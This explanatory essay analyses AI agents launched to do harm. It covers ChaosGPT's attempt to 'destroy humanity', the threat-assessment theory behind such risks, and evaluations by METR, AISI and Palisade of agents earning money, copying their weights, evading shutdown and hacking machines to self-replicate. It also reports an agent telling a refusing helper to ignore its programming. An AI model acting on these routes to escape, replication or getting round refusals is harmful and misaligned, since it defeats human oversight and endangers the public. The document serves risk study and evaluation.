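# Competence and intent as limits on AI agents launched to do harm

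## What turns a bad intention into a dangerous agent

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent needs to be given its goal only once. It picks a step, such as a web search or a computer command, carries it out, reads the result and picks another, until it finishes, fails or runs out of money. Members of the public have been able to run such agents at home since the spring of 2023, and anyone can type "destroy humanity" as the goal. Someone did this in April 2023 with an agent named ChaosGPT, which got as far as some web searches and tweets. No such request has come close to succeeding.

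An agent consists of a model and a scaffold (also called a wrapper or harness), the software that gives the model memory and tools and runs it in a loop. ChaosGPT ran on AutoGPT, an early and very popular scaffold. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, an AutoGPT user supplies only a high-level goal, and the language model writes a step-by-step plan and executes it. Anyone can put a newer model into an old scaffold, so a harmless set-up can become more capable without its owner learning anything.

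A human-launched rogue agent is one that a person deliberately gives a harmful goal and leaves to act largely on its own. Writers also use "rogue" for an agent that turns harmful against its owner's wishes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts the deliberate kind under malicious use, alongside bioterrorism, and covers loss of control in a separate chapter.

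Here, intent means a person's wish to cause harm, expressed as the goal they give the agent. Competence means the agent's ability to achieve a goal without skilled human help. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about people who might release a powerful agent because they want faster technological progress or think AIs deserve freedom, but these people lack intent in this sense.

### Capability times intent

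Analysts of war and espionage have long divided threats in a similar way. NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that laid out the Soviet threat for President Truman, already weighed Soviet "intentions and capabilities". In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer made a formula of the habit, in a paper about Cold War disarmament:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces a common saying among defence analysts, that threat equals capability times intent, to this line.

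Because Singer multiplies intent by capability, a low value for either one keeps the threat low. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with intent 1 and capability 0.01 scores 0.01. Averaging the factors would give the same attacker about a half, which is absurdly high for someone who hates a whole city but has only a penknife. Singer hoped to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. As Greenhough points out, the Cold War threat instead went away because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

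If threat is the product of competence and intent, extra competence adds threat in proportion to the intent already there. A tenfold gain in competence multiplies the threat by ten if somebody has already asked for the end of humanity, but adds nothing if nobody wishes any harm. So while agents are weak, competence is the factor to watch. If they become strong and common, it matters a great deal who wants to use them and for what.

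Singer was thinking of states, which have their own intentions and their own armies. When a person launches an AI agent to do harm, the intent is the person's, but most of the competence comes from software that many other people also use. A better model makes all of these users more capable at once, including those with the worst intentions.

Intent has no unit of measurement, so the numbers above only illustrate the formula's logic. Singer also wrote of *estimated* quantities and *perceived* threat, which can be badly wrong. *Danger Zone*, a review by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point of methods for assessing terrorism risk, describes a case in which analysts misread intent. American intelligence had indications that al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula meant to attack the United States, but misjudged them and was surprised when the group tried to bring down an airliner over Detroit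 on Christmas Day 2009. If an agent's instructions read "destroy humanity", its intent doesn't need to be estimated, but the estimate of its competence is likely to become outdated.

### What else has to be in place

Williams (2009), in *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, adds a third factor, authority, meaning whether an adversary has permission to attack a particular target in a particular way. A person acting alone with an agent doesn't need a commander's permission. The closest equivalent to a commander is the model's developer, whose safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans) can in effect deny permission.

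*Danger Zone* covers more than 60 articles and reports. Much of this literature treats capability and intent together as "threat", then adds how vulnerable the target is and how bad the consequences would be. For agents, at least four factors belong beside Singer's two, capability and intent.

The person needs access to a capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that developers keep dangerous abilities behind cloud services and check who their customers are. These controls work only while the model stays on the developer's computers, so they don't cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Safeguards are a separate obstacle, since a model may refuse a request even from a customer with a valid account. The agent also needs money and computers to run each step of its loop.

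The last factor is the target's defences, which vary enormously from one kind of attack to another. A software company can repair a flaw within hours of learning about it. Defenders respond more slowly to a new pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of the coronavirus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Agents of equal competence could therefore cause anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe, depending on the field in which they attack.

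When an attempt fails, an observer can tell that at least one factor was low, but not which one. The agent may not have been capable enough, or the model's developer may have closed the account in the first hour. These explanations lead to quite different forecasts, because a better model would solve the first problem, while an attacker could avoid the second by using an open-weight model.

### Why a rare wish can matter

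Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) why the few who do still matter. He used the phrase "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Some might act from hatred, revenge or delusion, and others just to see what would happen.

Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. No single person could level every city, but among billions of people there would plausibly be hundreds who would each destroy at least one. The danger depends on how many people have both the wish and the means to do it. If one person in a million has the wish, a group of ten people with the means almost certainly includes no one who would use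 them, while a group of 500 million includes about 500.

The more damage an act does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. In the first, they build a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive if this were possible. In the second, they make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. Civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists.

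Some groups have wanted to cause catastrophic harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The cult had also sought nuclear and biological weapons. Its intent was about as extreme as it could be, but its limited competence kept the death toll down.

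The size of the residual is much less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that around 3 per cent of people are sociopaths or psychopaths, but this is a poor guide because very few of them want to kill large numbers of strangers. The number can also change. Bostrom suspects that one spectacular attack would give more people the idea. The findings in *Danger Zone* are mixed on this. One study found an apparent surge of imitators after deadly vehicle attacks, while another found no clear copying of suicide attacks.

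Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes to shrink the residual through deradicalisation, which would lower the intent term in Singer's formula. Any reduction would help. But Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives, and where a single success is enough, he is surely right that a smaller residual still leaves too many people.

### The unilateralist's curse

Discussions of ChaosGPT often borrow another idea, and usually bend it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, were writing about people who mean well. Suppose that each of N people could take some action that would in truth do more harm than good. Each estimates its value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If the chance of so large an error is *p* for one person, the chance that at least one of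 them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^N

In one worked example, the true value of an action is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about one half, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. Nobody in the model is selfish or malicious. A real example is Thomas Austin, the grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting, expecting little harm.

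The Center for AI Safety applied the term "unilateralist's curse" to ChaosGPT on the grounds that once someone builds an AI that can do severe harm, only one person has to ask for it. The formula still applies, but *p* is now the chance that a person wants the harm, rather than the chance that a person makes a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues advise people in this position to share what they know, defer to one another, or act only when their estimate of the action's value exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of people who could act. This advice doesn't address a person who wants the harm and has judged the consequences correctly. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the common habit of talking as if the curse affected every kind of agent.

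In its original sense, the unilateralist's curse does apply to those who supply the models. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine several research teams that could each publish an AI system with biological skills. Most think it too risky, but one publishes anyway because it is excited about the lives the system might save, so the least cautious team decides for everyone. A well-meant misjudgement like this can put the system in the hands of the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could.

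### Three claims that people run together

"AI agents are dangerous in the wrong hands" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

An agent can help a skilled attacker, such as someone who already knows how to break into networks, work faster or against more targets at once. The attacker still brings most of the skill, and notices and takes over when the agent goes wrong. The number of people able to do harm hardly changes, but each of them does more of it. *Danger Zone* cites a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, though their individual attacks were no deadlier. Extra agents might have the same effect as extra recruits, but this is only an analogy.

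A bigger claim is that the agent replaces the attacker's skill. If so, people who could not have carried out an attack now can, and a rare wish to do harm matters because more of the people who have it can act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could raise the number by orders of magnitude. Good results with experts do not establish this, because a tool that doubles an expert's speed may be useless to a beginner, who cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one. Researchers therefore have to measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than without it, separately for experts and beginners.

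The claim may instead be that an agent can act alone for a long time. Once the owner types the goal and leaves, nobody is there to correct the agent's mistakes, so one made in the second hour may still be harming the plan in the twentieth. The agent may also have to pay for its own computers and find new ones when a provider shuts it off. If it can do all that, arresting the owner won't stop it. Launching it may still take skill, either to get past the safeguards or to build a better scaffold, so a beginner might be unable to launch an agent that could run alone for weeks.

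At any given date, one of these claims may be true and another false. ChaosGPT's owner asked it to act unattended for a long time, which is the hardest of the three, so its failure is poor evidence about whether the same model could have helped a competent criminal.

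## Spring 2023: ChaosGPT and the argument that it was harmless

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of AutoGPT, which the game designer Toran Bruce Richards put online at the end of March 2023 under the name Significant Gravitas. Anyone could download the code from GitHub, where programmers share their work, and by mid-April it topped the site's rankings. The project's front page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, described it as an experimental attempt to make GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, fully autonomous.

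### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it can't open a web page or save a file, and it remembers nothing from one request to the next except what the new request contains. AutoGPT supplied the missing parts. The user began by typing a name for the agent, a description of its character and a list of goals. After that the program went round and round a cycle, which Grootendorst breaks into five steps:

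1. The program writes a prompt that contains a summary of what has happened so far.
2. The model reads the prompt and proposes an action, such as a web search.
3. The program carries out the action.
4. The program turns the text of this exchange, including the result, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for passages with similar meanings.
5. It saves the embeddings in a database, so that later prompts can include the stored notes closest to the matter in hand.

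ChaosGPT's first reply, which Futurism reproduced, shows what the model contributed. Under the label "thoughts", the model wrote that it needed to "find the most destructive weapons available to humans". Under "reasoning", it wrote that this information would help it strategise. Its plan was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", analyse the results and write an article about them, and then design strategies for including the weapons in its long-term planning. In a final "criticism", it wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents.

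Only the search had any effect outside the program. The rest was text, which could affect later steps only if it was included in a later prompt. Apart from the user, the only check on whether the plan made sense was the "criticism" part of the model's own output. This plan doesn't make sense, because its final step, working out how to use the weapons, just restates the entire problem.

### What ChaosGPT did

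On 5 April 2023, an anonymous programmer posted a video, about 25 minutes long, of the agent at work. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the programmer had described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and given it five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The agent could browse the web, read and write files, run code and start other GPT agents. It ran in "continuous mode", so it would keep going until it reached its goals.

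The first search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear bomb ever detonated, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. ChaosGPT then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. It also started a helper agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research weapons further. The helper answered that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming, and when that didn't work, went back to searching Google alone.

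The account posted two tweets that morning, fifteen minutes apart. According to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, one asked what would happen if the agent got hold of a Tsar Bomba, and the other declared that humans were destructive and selfish and had to be eliminated. The account had 19 followers when Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) appeared two days later.

In a second video the agent changed course. The model generated a ranking of the five goals by how achievable they were, with a note that destroying humanity "might require me to gain more power and resources". Manipulation seemed feasible with what the agent already had, so the new plan was to read the comments on its own tweets, reply to them and look up manipulation techniques. This was a fair assessment of its position, and probably the most competent thing ChaosGPT ever produced, but the agent carried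 out the plan badly. The plan's self-criticism included avoiding exposure to the authorities, yet the account then posted publicly that "the masses are easily swayed", with the hashtag #Domination.

ChaosGPT had about 2,600 followers on 12 April, according to a second Vice report, *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*. Harrison Dupré later put the figure at about 10,000 in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*. Dupré thought that most were voyeurs, and the comments contained more derision than praise. By then several news outlets had covered the story, so the growth is weak evidence that the agent was persuasive.

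Reports disagree about which model ran the main loop. The Decoder says it was GPT-3.5, the older and weaker model. Hendrycks and colleagues imply that it was GPT-4 and say the project bypassed its safety filters. The text under the video mentions only OpenAI's official API, the paid service that lets outside programs use its models. AutoGPT's front page lists GPT-4 for generating text and GPT-3.5 for summaries, which points to GPT-4. But many people had no access to GPT-4 that spring and ran AutoGPT on GPT-3.5. The release notes for Auto-GPT version 0.4.4, from July 2023, say that the main model defaults to GPT-4 "once again", so the default had evidently been something else for a while. The Decoder may also have confused the main agent with its helper, which did run on GPT-3.5. The question will probably stay open unless the programmer comes forward.

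The answer matters less than one might expect, because GPT-4 was a poor agent too. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of how AI agents developed, reports that GPT-4 completed only 14 per cent of the tasks in WebArena, a test of how well agents carry out tasks on realistic websites.

### How the early agents failed

People with ordinary goals had no more success with AutoGPT than ChaosGPT's owner did. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looked for things it had accomplished and reported: "So far? Nothing, absolutely nothing." He then added that some users found it handy for market research. Otherwise it got distracted or confused, or left jobs half-finished. One user warned that it had to be watched in case it got stuck in a loop, which undermined its purpose as an autonomous agent. The few good reports mostly concerned things that GPT-4 could already do in a chat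 window.

AutoGPT's contributors warned in their list of limitations that the program was expensive to run and might do badly in complex, real-world business settings. They asked anyone who found that it did well there to "please share your results!" In the July release notes, they thanked the team for months of work to put the "Auto" back in Auto-GPT.

Most of these failures follow from the way the loop works. GPT-4's parameters stayed the same however often it failed, so only a note in the prompt could keep it from repeating a mistake. If the summary didn't mention that a link was broken, for example, the model received much the same prompt as before and was likely to try the link again. The Center for AI Safety newsletter listed repeated mistakes among the main weaknesses of these agents, along with poor long-term planning.

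Stored notes could also distract the agent. AutoGPT retrieved old notes that resembled the current step, whether or not they were important to it. An agent reading about bombs would retrieve its other notes about bombs, and enough of these could crowd out its reason for reading about them. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* describes a study of agent failures that similarly found that irrelevant material in the prompt leads the model astray. The study also found agents acting before they had checked the facts, filling gaps with plausible but wrong details, and breaking down under load.

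Agents could also choose the wrong tool. Readers can ignore a false sentence from a chatbot, but when an agent calls the wrong program or changes the wrong file, the mistake may be impossible to undo. According to the survey, the early agents were poorly equipped to recover because they treated each use of a tool as an isolated event, with no lasting record of the state of the job and no routine for checking that a step had worked.

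In 2023 it was hard to tell whether AutoGPT failed mainly because of its scaffold or its model, GPT-4. The answer mattered for forecasts because hobbyists could fix a bad scaffold within months but would have to wait for a better model. Arguably, a model that understood the world well should have managed even with a crude scaffold, so AutoGPT's failure was evidence of a weakness in GPT-4. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to answer questions in a chat, and nobody had yet trained a model of that size to work in a loop like AutoGPT's.

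### The case that nobody had much to fear

Vice's second report concluded that "we do not currently have much to fear". ChaosGPT could tweet and search the web, but it couldn't collect weapons and could barely manipulate anyone. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *ChaosGPT: An AI That Seeks to Destroy Humanity*, a developer said it was more like a troll than a hacker. The developer pointed out that passwords protect most critical systems and that the agent was no better at getting past them than an ordinary hacker. Anyone could run it on a laptop, and it would stop when the laptop was off.

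The argument looks stronger still when ChaosGPT is compared with the other AutoGPT agents of that month. Their owners wanted them to start businesses or do research, and had every reason to help them succeed. ChaosGPT's owner wanted, or claimed to want, the end of the world. All of the agents produced web searches, plans and some text. The goal changed what they wrote about but hardly changed what they achieved. ChaosGPT was limited by its competence. It already had the worst possible goal, internet access, the ability to run code and no instruction to stop, so it is difficult to see what more malice could have added.

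The helper's refusal was a success for OpenAI, which had trained its models to turn down such requests. It probably didn't change the outcome, because the helper could only have done more reading about weapons, but it shows that lack of competence wasn't the only obstacle. The owner's intent is also doubtful. Someone who wanted to kill people would be unlikely to publish the attempt on YouTube, and would have corrected the agent or given it better tools when it went wrong. ChaosGPT was a test of a terrible goal with almost no human effort behind it. A committed attacker using the same software might have done something more harmful, though still nothing close to the goal.

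Any improvement that made ordinary agents useful would also have made ChaosGPT more dangerous. The argument that it was harmless is therefore reassuring about the future only if there is a reason to think that such agents would stay incompetent.

### Constantin's reason to think it would last

In April 2023, Sarah Constantin agreed in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* that a powerful enough AI with goals of its own would threaten human existence, that people probably couldn't stop it, and that building one is physically possible. But she didn't expect such an AI in the 2020s, and thought it unlikely in the 2030s, because language models lacked two things that an agent needs.

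To pursue a goal, an agent needs causal reasoning to work out what would happen if it took one action rather than another. A system that has only learned from text which things go together, such as wind and swaying trees, may not know that shaking the trees won't make wind. It could write a convincing plan without understanding which steps would achieve the goal. ChaosGPT's plan to write an article as a step toward world domination fits this description well.

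The other is a goal that survives a change in how the agent represents the world. Constantin gave the example of a chess program trained on one format for describing the board, which generally couldn't transfer its skill to another. A person who wants to win at chess has the same goal whether the game is on a wooden board, on a screen or in a newspaper column. An agent acting in the world would need this stability because it would keep learning things that changed its picture of the world. Constantin concluded that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals "coherently and persistently".

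Readers on LessWrong disputed both points. One noted that it's easy to connect a chess program to a system that reads pictures of boards. Another replied that this makes two AIs with some code between them, and that the chess program still can't read a picture. The second reader is right about the chess program, but an agent is also a collection of parts, and the collection as a whole has to keep pursuing the goal. A third reader pointed out that an AI can learn about cause and effect by acting in video games, which takes few resources.

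Mowshowitz praised the essay but disagreed with most of it. He conceded that AutoGPT had no robust goals and called this "a key and perhaps fatal weakness", but he expected scaffolds to supply them, at least to the level that humans manage. He thought someone who can't code couldn't build this in a day, but "the whole internet tinkering at this for years" could. He also couldn't see how a working model of the world could leave out causes, so he expected AI models to gain causal reasoning as they improved, without anyone having to add it deliberately.

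Constantin had argued that there was little financial incentive to solve these problems, and that any breakthrough would have to come from a few dreamers willing to work for years in obscurity. Mowshowitz was most confident in disputing the point about money. He replied that real agents would be enormously valuable and that everyone could see it.

Constantin came round to this view about a year later, writing in *Rethinking AI*, "I no longer stand by that post as it's written." She now expected the industry to build minds as intelligent as ours eventually, and said she had badly underrated how hard people will work on a problem when there is "a giant pile of money" at the end of it. For example, she had assumed that nobody would put serious resources into AI-trained robots, and then the robot company Figure AI raised 675 million dollars. She kept one part of her original argument. She still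 thought that goal-seeking involved something special that an AI would need before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources, and that the models of the day didn't have it.

Mowshowitz predicted the direction of progress better than its timing. He correctly expected AutoGPT and similar agents to stay "severely limited" in the short term, with no string of disasters or triumphs. He also expected the most useful agents to be narrower than AutoGPT and to ask people for help. He expected the next generation of models to make agents much more robust, which it did. But he thought the agents available in April would look much worse than those available two weeks later, let alone two months later. Three months later, AutoGPT's contributors were still trying to make it autonomous.

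Mowshowitz's boldest forecast was that by the end of 2023 someone would have set agents loose on the internet that humans could not control or shut down. No such agent from 2023 is publicly known. OpenAI could stop an agent that depended on its API by closing the account. Mowshowitz also predicted that virtual worlds full of AI characters would make virtual reality much more popular, which did not happen. He had warned that much of his list of predictions would look silly by the end of May.

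Constantin was too confident that the obstacles would remain, and Mowshowitz expected tinkering with scaffolds to overcome them sooner than it did.

### The people who raised the alarm agreed that it was harmless

The best-known warnings about ChaosGPT did not depend on its being dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's April newsletter said that it lacked the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, and that the worst it could do was tweet. The newsletter still warned about it because of the unilateralist's curse, and because such agents reduce human oversight of what AI does.

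Mowshowitz wrote, "For now, AutoGPT is harmless," and he was glad that people were building such things because it avoided what he called an agent overhang. If everyone had waited to turn language models into agents until the models were extremely capable, the first person to write a scaffold would have created a very powerful agent overnight, and nobody would have had any practice in dealing with one. He argued that it was better to start with weak agents and get some warning as they improved, if people were going to build them anyway. ChaosGPT had already shown that some people would tell an AI to destroy humanity, and Mowshowitz could now give that as his answer to anyone who asked why an AI would want to.

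This only helps if people treat the early failures as warnings, but many took ChaosGPT as a reason to relax. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would say in advance what an agent would have to do to worry them. One candidate was the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad's test of whether an agent could make money on its own. An agent that made a profit might reinvest it and go on to acquire other resources.

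In May, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, took the argument furthest in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. A passage headed "Genocidal Humans" argues that the fastest route to a catastrophic AI is for someone with the skills and the means to build one on purpose. As with Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the danger depends on how many people have both the wish and the means, and a public recipe for a dangerous AI would supply the means. Bengio wrote that nuclear weapons are different because they take huge amounts of capital and expertise, and each bomb destroys only a city or a region.

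Bengio didn't expect safeguards to solve this. Users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months, and he expected that as hardware got cheaper, any hacker would be able to add their own instructions to an open-weight model. Those instructions could be genocidal if the AI were "powerful and intelligent enough, which is fortunately not yet the case". He cited Auto-GPT only as evidence that a model with little or no agency could be turned into a system that pursues goals.

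Much of this argument rests on the premise that superintelligent AI, meaning AI smarter than humans in every area, is possible. ChaosGPT could neither support nor undermine that premise. Bengio reasoned that such AI is possible because the brain is a biological machine and computers have advantages over brains. If he is right, a person who owns such an AI and wants to destroy humanity is plainly a danger to everyone. The argument is less informative about the wide range of capabilities between ChaosGPT and superintelligence, where an agent might be good enough to rob a company but not to outwit a government.

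### Three missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues were more specific in June. They called ChaosGPT "merely a warning" and said it couldn't make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. They thought more advanced agents could pose these risks in the near future. This list is more useful than a general remark that the agent wasn't clever enough, because researchers can test for each ability.

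The videos show ChaosGPT's lack of long-term planning. It could break a goal into steps, but the steps didn't lead to the goal, and when it ran into difficulty it tweeted instead. To carry out a plan, the agent would have needed intermediate results it could check and a way to return to the plan after a setback.

Hacking matters because it lets software obtain things its owner doesn't have, such as money, secrets or control of machines. ChaosGPT could run code, which is the basic tool for hacking, but it lacked the skill to find and exploit a weakness in somebody else's system.

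To survive and spread, an agent would have to copy itself to other computers, which in practice also means paying for or stealing them, and keep running when people tried to stop it. Researchers call this autonomous replication. ChaosGPT depended on its owner's computer and OpenAI account, and losing either would have ended it.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how much of each of the three abilities would be enough, and they don't mention physical means, although an agent trying to get a Tsar Bomba would need more than good software. In a later essay, Constantin makes a related point about science, that an AI trained only on digital data won't invent new hardware that works the first time, because that takes experiments. The three abilities also support one another. An agent that can break into computers has somewhere to copy itself, while one that can't plan would have trouble surviving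 for long. But an attacker may not need all three, since an agent that could hack but not replicate might still do a lot of damage before somebody switched it off.

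## From late 2023: tests of whether an agent can fund, copy and maintain itself

Of the three abilities ChaosGPT lacked, surviving and spreading is the easiest to divide into parts that researchers can test separately. A team at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early and detailed attempt to do this at the end of 2023.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, began by setting out what autonomous replication involves. The agent has to make money, for example through freelance work or crime, and buy computing power with it. It has to install its scaffold and weights (the parameters that make up the model) on new machines, and improve itself. It also has to notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

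The definition excludes stealing the weights from the developer, so that the test would stay useful if the weights had already leaked. It therefore suits human-launched agents well, since a person who downloads an open-weight model already has the weights.

### Four agents and twelve tasks

Kinniment and colleagues built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's model Claude. All four could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and start helper agents. The simplest agent's standing instructions gave its ultimate goal as "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible", which resembles the goals ChaosGPT's owner wrote.

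Each of the four agents tried 12 tasks once, and nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found a password in a set of files, two made a phone call, two looked up a vote count on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing a small language model on a rented server.

For the phone call, all the agents had an account with Twilio, a service that lets programs place calls, and had to work out how to use it. Two did so and spoke the required phrase. Of the other two, one stopped looking for the login details after a single guess, and the other wrongly concluded that the details were invalid.

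In one of the failed tasks, a direct test of survival, the agent had to make sure that its scaffold would restart within five minutes if the program crashed or the server rebooted. The Claude agent wrote a script for this, but guessed where the scaffold was instead of looking. It then tried to test the script by stopping the scaffold. The researchers had substituted a dummy program for the scaffold, but stopping the real one would have shut down the agent.

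The hardest tasks included a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. The agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched someone else with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of a login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a sign-up form. The model refused to continue ten times, in about 6 per cent of the agent's actions, but the researchers overrode the refusals because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. We can therefore be sure that this attack failed because the agent wasn't competent enough, whereas the cause of most failed attacks is unclear.

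The agents made many of the same mistakes as AutoGPT. They invented results, repeated failed commands, and sent out helpers without the passwords they needed. For one of the four agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from autonomous replication, and that casual users of the same models were very unlikely to get close. But they warned that this result gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, such as one trained with a hundred times as much effective computing power. Better scaffolds or further training might also make replication possible. They had a little evidence that training could help, since the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, even though OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate.

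The researchers chose tasks that were easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that fails most of them almost certainly can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still be unable to. The test therefore becomes less informative as agents improve.

### How one copy could become many

METR now calls the danger rogue replication, and published a threat model under that name in November 2024. It defines the term as the ability of AI systems to get and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and to evade shutdown.

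The process starts when a capable model gets out of its developer's control. Somebody might steal or leak the weights, or the model might copy itself out. A person can also download an open-weight model and set it loose on purpose, in which case the agent doesn't have to do anything to get out.

The agent then has to earn money to keep running. Kinniment and colleagues point out that even crude methods, such as blackmail, ransomware or paying people to commit crimes, could do serious harm if a large population of agents used them. The agents could spend the proceeds on more copies, faster computers, better scaffolds or further training, and perhaps eventually on training a more capable successor. If thousands or millions of copies ran for years, it would be very hard to know the limits of what they could do.

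Meanwhile, people would be trying to stop these agents. METR mentions law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams. Banks and cloud companies can close accounts, and the owner of a hacked computer can wipe it.

Whether the population grows depends on R, the average number of working copies that each copy starts before somebody shuts it down. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. If R is 2, a single agent has about a thousand descendants in the tenth generation. If R is 0.9, a thousand agents dwindle to about 350 over ten generations, and eventually to none. Defenders can therefore eliminate the population without catching every copy at once, provided they catch copies fast enough to keep R below 1.

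A human-launched agent can do harm even if R is zero, because its owner can pay for the computers and restart it after a crash.

METR's published estimates concern agents without such an owner. In November 2025 it considered whether OpenAI's models might become capable of rogue replication within six months. It measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an agent completes in half of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. An aggressive projection reached about 13.5 hours by April 2026, and METR believed that most other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. It judged these time horizons too short for rogue replication, which it called "very unlikely" for such agents.

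Part of the reason was that agents did worse in messy surroundings than in tests. METR noted that agents that could solve hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. Running a criminal business while wanted by the police takes much more reliability than either task.

METR acknowledged that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. It had been making such forecasts for only about eight months, and it relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified. It also left misuse out of the assessment, so its estimate doesn't cover an agent with a determined owner. In any case, the six months ended in the spring of 2026.

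METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment by then. But METR's researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, doubted that a large one could have survived a determined effort to shut it down.

### RepliBench: better at buying computers than at keeping them

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a larger set of tests called RepliBench. Its 20 evaluations measure skills that an agent would need to spread across the internet. In one, the agent has to buy computing power from a cloud company, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

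In December 2025 AISI published results for 11 of the 20. These covered obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computers, copying the model onto them, and staying there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computers. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and to keep their access. These later steps are harder than copying a file, because the agent has to copy a working system, with its weights, software and settings, onto an unfamiliar machine, and then keep it running when something changes.

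Success rates on separate steps also overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole job. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. It could retry after a failure, but a failed attempt may alert a bank or a cloud company, and AISI notes that a real agent would have to remain undetected throughout. AISI also says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in practice.

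*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, found related weaknesses in a range of open-weight and commercial models. The models had trouble keeping track of earlier information, and groups of agents made poor decisions together. Both problems would matter more if agents had to run for a week rather than an hour.

AISI also looked for models that tried to replicate without being asked. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute reported that there was "not yet evidence" of this. That is good news about models turning against their users, but it has little bearing on human-launched agents, because their owners can ask them to replicate.

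### Copying by breaking in

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested a harder version of the copying step. The agent had to break into a computer over a network rather than rent one, install a copy of a model and its scaffold there, and start the copy. The copy could then attack the next machine. Palisade's researchers concluded that "autonomous AI self-replication is no longer hypothetical", as Min (2026) reported in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*.

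Their success rates varied widely between models:

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports an improvement from 6 to 81 per cent in one year on a step that had been among the weakest.

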